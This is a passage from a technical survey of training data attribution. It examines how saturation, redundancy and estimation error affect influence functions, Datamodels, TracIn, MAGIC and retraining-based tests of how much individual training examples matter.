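The filters also let some direct evidence through. The phrase "those products" shows a determiner agreeing with a noun, but it counted as indirect evidence because "products" was not on the filter's word list. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how common such cases were.

Removing influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but this extra drop was generally smallest for phenomena the models had learned well (the rank correlation between original accuracy and the extra drop was −0.78). This is consistent with well-learned phenomena having redundant support, though the correlation can't distinguish redundancy from a large margin in the models' preferences. There were exceptions, such as the rule for where "only" permits words like "ever". The models originally got 82% right on this, but the extra drop was 42 points.

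### Facts without the sentences that state them

Sindlinger and colleagues tested fact tracing by comparing models trained on full and filtered data. The same comparison shows how much a model can still do when the relevant sentences are removed from its training data. Both models in each pair started from the same parameters. They studied grammar as well as facts, using up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. For grammar, they used text from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents, in four sizes starting at 68 million tokens. For facts, they also trained a pair on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

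The four grammatical properties were reflexives ("the boy hurt himself"), words such as "anymore" that need a negation or similar context, quantifiers after "there are", and the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?" The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as a country and its capital. Each fact has three differently worded templates and between 5 and 60 possible answers. A model counted as having learned a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in all three templates. Sindlinger and colleagues focused on facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

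Filtering cut accuracy on these facts by only 3.7 and 3.2 points. For grammar, the largest models lost between 6.8 and 32 points, and a smaller model, trained on 1.3 billion tokens, lost 44 on reflexives. This looks as if facts have far more backup than grammar does. The counts of individual test items give a different picture:

| Property | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, filtered | Learned items lost | Items gained |
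|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 750 (47%) | 103 |
| Words like "anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 86 (38%) | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 981 (7%) | 1 |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 587 (33%) | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 113 (46%) | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 659 (40%) | 158 |

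The models lost 46% and 40% of the facts they had learned, about the same share as for reflexives and the "anymore" words. The net drop is small because the full model had never learned most of the facts in the denominator, and because gains on other facts offset more than half of the losses.

Some of the gains were side effects of the filter. With most mentions of Warsaw removed, for example, the model is less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic, so "Prague" can become its top answer. Other gains were probably due to chance. Each setting had only one training run, and the two models in a pair saw the data in different orders, so some facts near the threshold would have changed status even without the filter. Chance produces about as many losses as gains. If all 158 gains on Wikipedia came from chance, then roughly 158 of the 261 losses did too, and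 the filter caused only about 100. The filter therefore probably caused between about 100 and 261 losses for Wikipedia, and between about 20 and 52 for Common Corpus.

However, similar percentages can reflect different degrees of loss, because guessing gets half of the grammar pairs right but at most about 0.1% of the facts right under all three templates. The 49.9% on reflexives is therefore consistent with a complete loss. The 61 facts that survived filtering on Common Corpus and the 398 on Wikipedia can't be luck, so more than half of the learned facts had some other support.

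Part of that support may come from sentences that the filter left in. It kept sentences about a single entity if that entity had 30,000 or more mentions in the corpus, so sentences about France alone remained. The filter recognised official names, listed aliases and words such as "French", but it would have missed a sentence with a misspelling or an unlisted nickname. If such sentences preserved a fact in the model, the explanation is example redundancy, not feature redundancy.

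Some grammar filters removed more of their target sentences than others, which makes the comparison with facts even harder. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the filters removed every sentence containing a listed word form. The filtered model was then tested on sentences containing words that had almost never appeared in its training data, so almost no other cue was available. For quantifiers after "there are", where accuracy fell least, a manual check found that the filter caught only 78% of the relevant sentences, and for question word order it caught 62%.

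Another possible source of support is an answer prior, a general tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question. A model that assigns "Paris" a high probability after any mention of a capital will get France right without having learned anything about France. Requiring three templates doesn't rule this out, because the same preference can operate in all three. An answer prior is a second cue, so a fact that survives because of one is a case of feature redundancy, though people wouldn't usually call this knowing the fact.

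The rest of the benchmark gives a rough estimate of how often a model answers correctly with little direct support. The full Wikipedia model answered 13.4% of all 7,731 facts correctly. Subtracting the well-supported facts leaves about 377 correct answers among the other 4,510, or 8.4%. On Common Corpus, the figure is 2.3%. The facts that survived filtering made up 12.4% of the well-supported facts on Wikipedia and 10.1% on Common Corpus. Answer priors, related facts and the occasional direct sentence could therefore account for much of the survival on Wikipedia, but they seem to explain less of it on Common Corpus. The comparison is loose because the poorly supported facts involve different entities and some had up to nine supporting sentences.

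## How many examples must be removed before the model changes?

One way to measure redundancy is to count how many training examples must be removed before the model's answer changes. If the answer depends on one example, the count is one and there is no redundancy. Suppose instead that a hundred examples each add 0.05 to the log-odds of the right answer, for a total of 5. Removing one example lowers the answer's probability from 0.9933 to 0.9930. After 99 removals the probability is still 0.51, and the hundredth lowers it to 0.50, so the model no longer favors the right answer. Real predictions fall at both ends of this range and in between.

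### Predictions that depend on one example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for predictions with no redundancy. They define how strongly a network memorises training example $i$ as

$$\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

The influence of a training image $i$ on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image instead of $i$. Both quantities are effects of removing $i$ on accuracy, averaged over training runs. Feldman and Zhang estimated both with the random-subset method described earlier, training each network on 70% of the data.

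A training image and a test image counted as a high-influence pair if they were in the same class, the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Networks trained | High-influence pairs | Test images in a pair | Of these, in only one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 4,000 | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
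| ImageNet (photographs) | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

About 9% of CIFAR-100 test images depend noticeably on particular training images, and for most of these only one training image passes the thresholds. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to a long tail of rare cases. If the training data contain only one photograph of an unusual kind of bee, a network has to memorise that photograph to recognise similar bees in the test set.

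One check of the CIFAR-100 result involved deleting every training image that appeared in a high-influence pair and retraining 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and the paired images accounted for 2.38 of those points. Having less training data can't explain this, because the drop in accuracy would then have spread across the other test images too.

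The effect is weaker for memorised examples in general. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. Many memorised images are mislabelled or very unusual, so memorising them does little to help a network classify other images.

Measuring the influence of a single example reliably requires training many networks. Feldman and Zhang prove a bound that gives a typical error of at most 0.035 with 4,000 networks, far below the 0.15 threshold. But when they selected CIFAR-100 pairs twice, using 2,000 networks each time, only about 82% of the pairs in each selection also appeared in the other. A workshop abstract, *How many trained neural networks are needed for influence estimation*, concludes that the number is large but hard to state in general,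 because it depends on the randomness of training and the difficulty of the test example.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needs less computation, but it missed nearly all the memorised images. They trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This found 38 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation above 0.25, whereas retraining whole networks found 18,099. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed very little of its effect.

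### Why a high score is safer for rare examples

A high value from these experiments is good evidence that deletion would matter, because the other training examples didn't make up for the missing one. The evidence isn't perfect, because the networks train on only part of the data, where a substitute may also be missing. Suppose two training images are interchangeable, and either is enough for the network to classify a test image correctly. When a network trains on 70% of the data without the first image, the second is also missing 30% of the time, so each image gets an influence of 0.3. Both pass the threshold, even though deleting just one from the full dataset would change nothing. But such a test image would appear in two pairs, and 774 of the 888 test images appear in only one, so this problem can affect at most 114 of them.

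High gradient-based scores are also more reliable for rare examples, for a similar reason. If no other example teaches the same thing, nothing can take the example's place after deletion. In the earlier model with ten copies, the unique example's score was lower than its true removal effect. A low score is still unreliable, because it may only mean that the network fitted the example closely.

### Rare and common texts in language models

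Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same definition to text, measuring performance by the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. They trained 400 models on each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia articles). Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents.

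In the news collection, a report written in capital letters had a memorisation value of 0.65, meaning that accuracy on its tokens was 65 percentage points higher for models trained on it than for models that were not. A stock-options notice generated from a template had a value of only 0.036, because many other notices have nearly the same wording. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-copy, those with more near-copies tended to have lower values (correlation −0.39).

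Researchers find the reverse for word-for-word reproduction, which becomes more common the more often a text is repeated in the training data. Both findings can be true because a model can learn a frequent text very well without depending on any particular copy of it.

Because this test trains on only a quarter of the data, it measures a larger effect for duplicated examples than removing one from the full dataset would. Suppose any one of ten copies is enough to produce the effect. The other nine are all missing from a random quarter about 7.5% of the time, so each copy has about 7.5% of the value it would have alone. Removing one copy from the full dataset would have no effect.

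Zhang and colleagues also measured the influence of each training document on texts the models hadn't trained on. Usually, every document had at most a tiny effect on a given text. The exceptions were mostly near-copies of the text or reports of the same event. The largest influence among their published examples, 0.378, was between two copies of one news article whose web addresses differed only in "http" and "https". The models made 60 passes through their data, and memorisation increased with the number of passes. Single documents therefore probably matter even less in models trained on most of their data only once.

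### Predictions that depend on tens or hundreds of examples

*Datamodels* estimates how many training images must be removed before networks, on average, misclassify a given test image. The procedure for CIFAR-10 has four steps.

1. Train 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and record the margin for every test image.
2. For each test image, fit a linear model that predicts the margin by adding up a weight for every training image present. A penalty sets most weights to zero.
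3. Remove the 10, 20, 40 and so on images with the largest weights, retraining several networks each time. Estimate the number at which the average margin reaches zero, and add 20% to be safe.
4. Remove that many images, retrain, and check that the networks now get the test image wrong on average.

For 300 randomly chosen test images, the estimated numbers were:

| Training images removed | Share of test images that networks then misclassify |
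|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | 20% |
| Fewer than 100 | over 25% |
| 250 or fewer | about half |

Retraining confirmed the estimate for more than 90% of the 300 images. The confirmed numbers are upper limits, because removing fewer examples might also be enough.

Even 250 images are only 0.5% of the training set, though they would be 5% of one class. Removing images at random does far less damage. Networks trained on a random half of the data, without the other 25,000 images, still reached about 90% accuracy. Half of these predictions are therefore robust to losing a random half of the data but not to losing a few hundred chosen images.

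The count also depends on how well the researcher chooses which examples to remove. When *Datamodels* used other rankings to choose them, including influence functions and TracIn, even the best required more than 600 removals to change 20% of the predictions. So if removing a few hundred top-ranked examples has no effect, the prediction may have highly redundant support in the training data, or the ranking may be poor.

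### When adding up the weights works

Adding up the weights of a group of images also predicts the effect of removing the whole group. *Datamodels* removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, choosing them by influence function, TracIn, similarity of internal representations, highest weight, or lowest weight. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images.

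The margin partly explains this, since it doesn't flatten as the loss does. The weights also come from networks trained without many of the other images, so they include some of the value that redundancy hides in the full dataset. How much depends on the size of the random subsets. Suppose an answer needs at least one of ten copies, and losing them all lowers the margin by 1. If each subset contains a random half of the data, a copy makes a difference only when the other nine are missing, so each copy's weight is $0.5^9$, or about 0.002, and the ten weights add up to 0.02. If each subset contains a random tenth, each weight is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, and they add up to 3.9. Neither total is close to the actual drop of 1. *Datamodels* reports that different subset sizes are better for predicting different kinds of removal.

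*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* describes another case in which the effect of removing a group of examples can't be predicted by adding up the effects of removing each one. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly only if more than half of a set of related images are in its training data. With 20 related images, removing any nine changes nothing, but removing a tenth makes the network fail. Removing any one image from the full set has no effect, so the individual effects add up to zero even for a group of ten.

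The same work tested 1,000 images and found that linear predictions fitted worst for images near the decision boundary, where a small change in margin is enough to flip the answer. This may be partly because the measure divides the error by the average squared margin, which is small near the boundary. The pattern is still a good reason to confirm removal sets by retraining.

### Searching for the smallest set

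For binary classifiers, searching with influence functions takes less computation. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) estimates how much each training example affects the predicted probability, sorts the examples by this estimate, and removes them from the top until the estimated total is enough to flip the prediction. A second version recomputes the estimates as it removes examples, much like the adaptive method that Hu and colleagues analysed.

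The search doesn't always find a set of examples whose removal flips the prediction, and the reported set sizes cover only the predictions that were flipped. These sizes may make predictions look more fragile than they are, because the predictions with the most redundant support in the training data are probably among the failures.

Flipping a prediction takes fewer examples if they are mislabelled rather than removed. In *Datamodels*, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the CIFAR-10 test images. If a wrong label simply reversed an image's contribution, mislabelling would take half as many images as removal, but 35 is about a seventh of the 250 needed for removal. Mislabelled images evidently have a larger effect than correctly labelled ones, probably because the network fits them badly at first and they produce large gradients. *Relabeling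 Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) searches for the smallest set to relabel, and finds that its size correlates with the model's predicted probability and with the amount of label noise in the data.

### Removing up to a quarter of the data

Some of the groups that Koh and colleagues removed were much larger, up to a quarter of the training data. Summed influence scores ranked these groups accurately on five datasets: hospital readmissions (20,000 examples), spam (4,137), photographs of dogs and fish (1,800), handwritten digits (55,000), and statements about chemicals and diseases (24,177). All the models were binary or multiclass logistic regressions.

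Koh and colleagues formed groups in seven ways. Some groups contained examples with similar features or gradients, and others contained the most helpful or most harmful examples for a test point. Two kinds were drawn at random, either from one class or from the whole dataset. The effect of removing a random group should be easy to estimate, since the remaining data still resemble the full dataset and the parameters move little. The high correlations are more surprising for the groups of similar examples, which the researchers had used to try to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible.

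As with the ten copies, the scores usually underestimated the effect of removal because influence functions keep the curvature fixed. A Newton step, which recalculates the curvature after the removal, came close to the retraining results on most of the datasets tested. The fixed curvature explains the shortfall but not why the scores ranked the groups accurately, since in theory the shortfall could vary enough between groups to change their order.

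A consistent underestimate matters when someone uses the scores to decide how many examples to delete. With the ten copies, someone relying on the summed scores would remove nine to reach a target rise in query loss, even though removing five would already exceed it.

The ranking was also fairly accurate for groups that arise naturally. Koh and colleagues grouped the 392,702 sentence pairs in the MultiNLI dataset by the crowdworker who wrote them. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

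### Removing top-ranked documents from language models

The usual test for language models is to remove the documents that a method ranks highest, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of random documents. The random comparison is needed because removing any documents can reduce the number of training steps, which may itself harm the model.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran this test on fine-tuning data. They compared random removal with removal guided by TracIn at the last checkpoint and by EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the Hessian. TracIn and EK-FAC ranked documents by their influence on 50 validation examples taken together. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and a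 7-billion-parameter model on two reading-comprehension datasets, DROP and RACE. Each result is an average of five retrained models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher is worse.

| Task and measure | Documents removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
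| DROP, accuracy | 500 of 8,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy | 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Documents ranked highly by EK-FAC clearly mattered more than random ones, but the effects were modest for the amount of data removed. On DROP, the model still answered 38% of the 50 questions correctly after 2,000 documents were removed, or 40 per question. On RACE, removing the top-ranked quarter of the data lowered the score by only 7 points more than removing a random quarter. The model had probably learned much of what it needed before fine-tuning, from data that this test does not remove.

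Ruis and colleagues caution that accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so it's hard to know in advance how many documents must be removed to change it. They also caution that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document, so a small effect from removing many doesn't show that the estimates were wrong.

### How much depends on the ranking

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that ranking documents better can greatly increase the effect of removing the same number of them. They used FTRACE, the fact-tracing benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues, and replaced the gradient of each token's loss with the gradient of its log-odds. This cancels the factor $1-p$ that gives well-learned tokens low scores. At the largest number of removals, the drop in factual accuracy rose from 8% to 40% for TRAK,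 averaged over eight retrained models. With a second change, which scores each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, the drop rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product.

Much of the apparent redundancy behind TRAK's original 8% came from saturation in the scores, which had kept important documents out of the removal set. Someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that plenty of the remaining documents also supported the facts.

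Redundancy in turn makes the ranking harder. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value, and varied the number of differently worded documents about each function. They measured what share of a function's $N$ documents appeared among the $N$ highest-ranked. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Random ranking would give 0.02 at every $N$, because there were always 50 functions. Removing TRAK's top 50 documents would leave at least 45 of the 50 relevant ones in the training data, so the model would very likely still know the function. With both of Yu and colleagues' changes, EK-FAC and the gradient dot product found nearly all the relevant documents.

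### Removal during pretraining

Removing fine-tuning examples leaves in place what a model learned in pretraining, so tests that train from scratch are more informative about redundancy. In the grammar experiments of Dai and colleagues, which trained from scratch, removing top-scoring sentences did more damage than removing random ones. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also retrains from scratch, leaving out the top-ranked training samples for one generated sentence at a time. It measures how far the sentence's likelihood moves in either direction, and random samples had the smallest effect. Because the measure combines both directions, a large value shows that the samples affected the sentence's likelihood, but not whether they raised it.

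Partway through pretraining, *Rewriting History* (2025) replaces documents relevant to a test item, which keeps the amount of training the same. Replacing them made the models learn less about the item. Replacing documents chosen by BM25, the word-matching formula, generally had a larger effect than replacing the same number chosen by DPR, a search method that compares learned representations of texts. Simple word overlap can thus be a reasonable way to find both documents that state a fact and documents that a model depends on.

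Retraining soon takes too much compute as models grow. *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) checked its attribution method by retraining GPT-2 on subsets of the training data, but used tail-patch scores for a model with 70 billion parameters. These scores measure how much the probability of an answer rises after a little more training on the retrieved examples. They take much less compute than retraining, but they measure the effect of adding data to a finished model. If the model already gives the answer a high probability, more training on the examples it learned the answer from will barely raise that probability, even if it could not have learned the answer without them.

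## How can saturation and redundancy be told apart from estimation error?

When a researcher removes a high-scoring example, retrains the model and finds no change, the cause may be saturation or redundancy. The score may also be a bad estimate, or a good estimate of something other than the effect of retraining without the example. Another possibility is that the change is real but smaller than the random variation between training runs. A better attribution method would correct a bad estimate, but removing redundant data would still have little effect.

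### What influence functions estimate instead of retraining

Neural networks violate the influence function's assumptions because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, they often have many equally good optima and developers usually stop training them before they converge. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divide the resulting mismatch between real retraining and the influence function into five parts. They start with retraining and change one thing at a time until they reach the influence function.

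1. **Warm-start gap.** Real retraining starts from the initial parameters. The influence function describes a small move away from the trained parameters, so the first change is to start from those.
2. **Proximity gap.** A network's Hessian often has no usable inverse, so practical methods add a constant, called damping, to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained parameters.
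3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, continuing it without the example also improves the fit to all the other data. To remove this side effect, Bae and colleagues in effect replace the training labels with the network's own predictions, which it already fits perfectly.
4. **Linearisation error.** The influence function follows a straight line where the true response curves.
5. **Solver error.** Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

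After the changes in steps 1 to 3, the quantity is no longer the removal effect. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ measures how far the network's prediction on a training input has moved and $\lambda$ is the damping. The formula raises the loss on example $z$ while holding the other predictions and the parameters close to where they were. That differs from never training on $z$, because a network that learned something and then moved away from it need not match one that never learned it.

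Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by deleting one random training example at a time, 20 times per network, and comparing the networks' outputs. In logistic regression, all five were small. In neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were much larger than the linearisation and solver errors. The table shows how well influence functions ranked the effects of the deletions on test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

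| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.23, so every correlation for retraining from scratch is consistent with zero. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of deleting data and retraining. This is a good defence of using them to find mislabelled data, but not of using them to predict that effect.

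### Which way the errors point

Bae and colleagues measured the gaps as distances, which don't show whether an estimate is too large or too small. The warm-start and non-convergence gaps can probably cause errors in either direction. Linearisation usually makes the estimate too small for groups of helpful examples, as the ten copies showed.

Damping makes the predicted parameter shift too small. In a direction with curvature $h$, damping of $\lambda$ multiplies the shift by $h/(h+\lambda)$. Bae and colleagues used damping of 0.001, which leaves 99.9% of the shift in a direction with curvature 1 but only 9% in a direction with curvature 0.0001. LiSSA, a common solver, has a similar effect when it is stopped early.

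Damping can also raise redundant examples in the ranking. Many similar examples produce high curvature, so damping barely lowers their scores, but it greatly lowers the score of an example that supplies most of the curvature in its own direction. In the earlier comparison, the unique example's score was 42 times that of one of the ten copies. Damping of 100 would cut that ratio to 8, when the true ratio is 108. With very heavy damping, the influence function ranks examples as the gradient dot product does, without lowering scores for redundancy.

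Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, study the error that comes from keeping the curvature fixed, which makes scores too low. For logistic regression they apply the correction described earlier, multiplying each example's predicted parameter shift by

$$\frac{1}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The corrected shifts still add up across examples.

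The correction matters most when a model has many parameters for its amount of data. Without a ridge penalty, the leverages in logistic regression add up to the number of parameters $d$, so their average over $n$ training examples is $d/n$. One of the paper's datasets has 1,600 sound recordings and 512 features, so the average leverage is 0.32. At that leverage, the plain influence function predicts only 68% of the corrected shift. For a dataset of 40,000 film reviews with the same number of features, the average is 0.013 and the correction hardly matters. A ridge penalty lowers these averages.

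Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data in five classification tasks. The plain influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version came close to the effect measured by retraining. Leverage can therefore explain why some examples matter more than their scores suggest, but it can't explain why removing a high-scoring example has no effect.

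The rescaled version does not solve redundancy either. For one of the ten copies with the ridge penalty, it predicts exactly the right shift in $\theta$, 0.0091. For all ten, it adds these predictions up to 0.091, but the true shift is 0.91. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their estimate stays close to a more accurate one when different examples have little overlap in their gradients and curvature, but copies overlap completely.

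### Outliers that score high for everything

Some examples have such large gradients that they score high for many unrelated queries. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measures how often this happens by finding the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images and counting the distinct examples. The count would be 10,000 if every test image had its own top example.

| Method | Digits, distinct top examples | Mean probability of their labels | CIFAR-10, distinct top examples | Mean probability of their labels |
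|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| RelatIF, by parameter change | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| RelatIF, by change in loss | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

The low probabilities show that the influence function mostly picked examples that the models fit badly. RelatIF divides each score by a measure of how much the example affects the whole model, much like the renormalised scores described earlier. To explain a network's guess at the language of the surname "Vasyukov", the influence function picked Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, while RelatIF picked Russian names ending in "kov".

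Barshan and colleagues then removed the training example that each method ranked highest for each of 100 digit images and retrained a logistic regression model. Removing the influence function's choice changed the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 and 0.0086 for the two versions of RelatIF. These differences are within the margin of error, but removing the influence function's choices changed the parameters about ten times as much. The high scores were therefore not mistakes in this simple model, because the outliers did affect the test image, along with nearly everything else.

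In a neural network, an outlier's high score is less trustworthy because its large gradient magnifies any error in its small overlap with the query. This error can give the outlier a high score when removing it has no effect, even if the query isn't saturated and the outlier isn't redundant.

### Influence that fades during training

An accurate score at one checkpoint may say little about the model many steps later. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, compare two training runs that differ only in a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on some examples. They prove that the distance between the runs' parameters is at most

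$$C\epsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change, and $C$ limits the size of the disturbance. An upper bound like this could be far too pessimistic, but in their experiments with BERT (a language model) and ResNet (an image classifier), the runs did drift apart exponentially.

They then tested whether scores could still predict the results. Starting from a checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time and continued training with the batches in the same order. They compared the scores with the changes in loss for 32 training and 16 test examples, repeating this 25 times for BERT and 9 times for ResNet. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For ResNet, it was never as high and fell steadily. The drift makes scores uninformative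 rather than consistently too high or too low.

Schioppa and colleagues also identify a term missing from TracIn. TracIn adds up the steps as if removing an example left later steps unchanged, but those steps start from different parameters and so have different gradients. For the ten copies, the later steps shrink the effect of an early copy, so TracIn overestimates it. In the BERT and ResNet experiments, the effect on the parameters grew faster than TracIn's formula implies, which suggests that TracIn underestimates it there.

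Wang and colleagues include the missing term in the formula given earlier, so their estimate depends on when training used the example. Influence functions can't reflect this timing because they use only the final parameters.

Fading may not be inevitable. Wang and colleagues prove, under assumptions that simplify real training, that the error of their estimate does not grow with the number of training steps if the learning rate is small enough for the length of the run. The result shows that long runs can be predictable, but it does not establish that they usually are.

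### Removal effects that change with the random seed

Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured how well removal effects agree between training runs that differ only in a random choice, such as the initial parameters. They trained small networks on 1,000 images to distinguish zeros from ones, and on about 800 images to distinguish the letters A and B. For each test image, they ranked the training images by removal effect and compared the rankings across four random initialisations.

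| Measure | Correlation between initialisations, digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.963 |

Removal effects also correlated weakly, at most 0.15, when the order of the data or the batch size changed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that removal effects are a poor standard for judging attribution methods. The gradient cosine is far more stable, but that doesn't make it a better predictor of removal effects, because the cosine between two images can be the same in every network even if removing one of them has a different effect each time.

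Saturation and redundancy should also be strongest in these tasks, because the networks were 95% to 100% accurate and hundreds of images showed the same digit or letter. The true effect of removing one image was probably tiny, so random variation would outweigh it even if every removal had a consistent average effect.

The correlations indicate how much averaging would help. If each measured effect is a stable part plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.043 means the noise has about 22 times the variance of the stable part. Two averages, each over 200 initialisations, would then have a correlation of 0.9. For the letters, this would take about 1,100 initialisations. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several runs, which they found made the scores much more stable.

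*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the result of training on a dataset as a distribution of possible models, and an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. A researcher can measure the change in the average or the variance, or use the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

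These measures can disagree about which example matters most. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance a lot but the mean very little, and confirmed this by retraining. So an example whose removal doesn't change the average prediction may still make the model's predictions more consistent across runs.

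### Differentiating through the whole training run

Fixing every random choice in training makes the trained model an exact function of the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses this to calculate the influence function without the usual approximations. It gives each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies the example's loss throughout training, so a weight of 1 includes the example and 0 removes it. It then runs training once and works backwards through every step to find how the final query loss $f$ depends on each weight.

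For any set $S$ of removed examples, the prediction, in the notation of Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, is

$$f(\mathbf 1-\mathbf 1_S)-f(\mathbf 1)\;\approx\;-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

One backward pass predicts the effect of every possible removal on only one query, and it takes three to five times as much computation as training. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for many queries by running the backward pass on combinations of them and estimating the individual scores from the results.

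Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the same random choices. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. As they removed more data, up to 20%, the predictions became less accurate, which they attribute to curvature.

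MAGIC computes an exact derivative of a fixed training run, so it has no warm-start, proximity, non-convergence or solver error, and no variation between seeds. Its only remaining error comes from the loss changing nonlinearly as the weights fall from 1 to 0. Saturation and redundancy cause this nonlinearity, but so do examples that work only in combination and training that reacts erratically to small changes. MAGIC needs training to respond smoothly to the weights, and many standard training procedures must be adjusted to do so.

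The case of ten copies without a penalty shows how large the error can be. We can work out the exact derivative by hand, and the table gives the result when all ten copies lose the same share of their weight.

| Weight removed from each copy | Predicted rise in loss | True rise | True rise divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000000095 | 0.000000105 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.00000095 | 0.0000027 | 2.9 |
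| 50% | 0.0000048 | 0.0016 | 332 |
| 100% | 0.0000095 | 0.5 | 52,000 |

The derivative is exact and predicts the effect of small changes well, but it is useless for predicting the effect of complete removal, because the loss is saturated and the copies are redundant.

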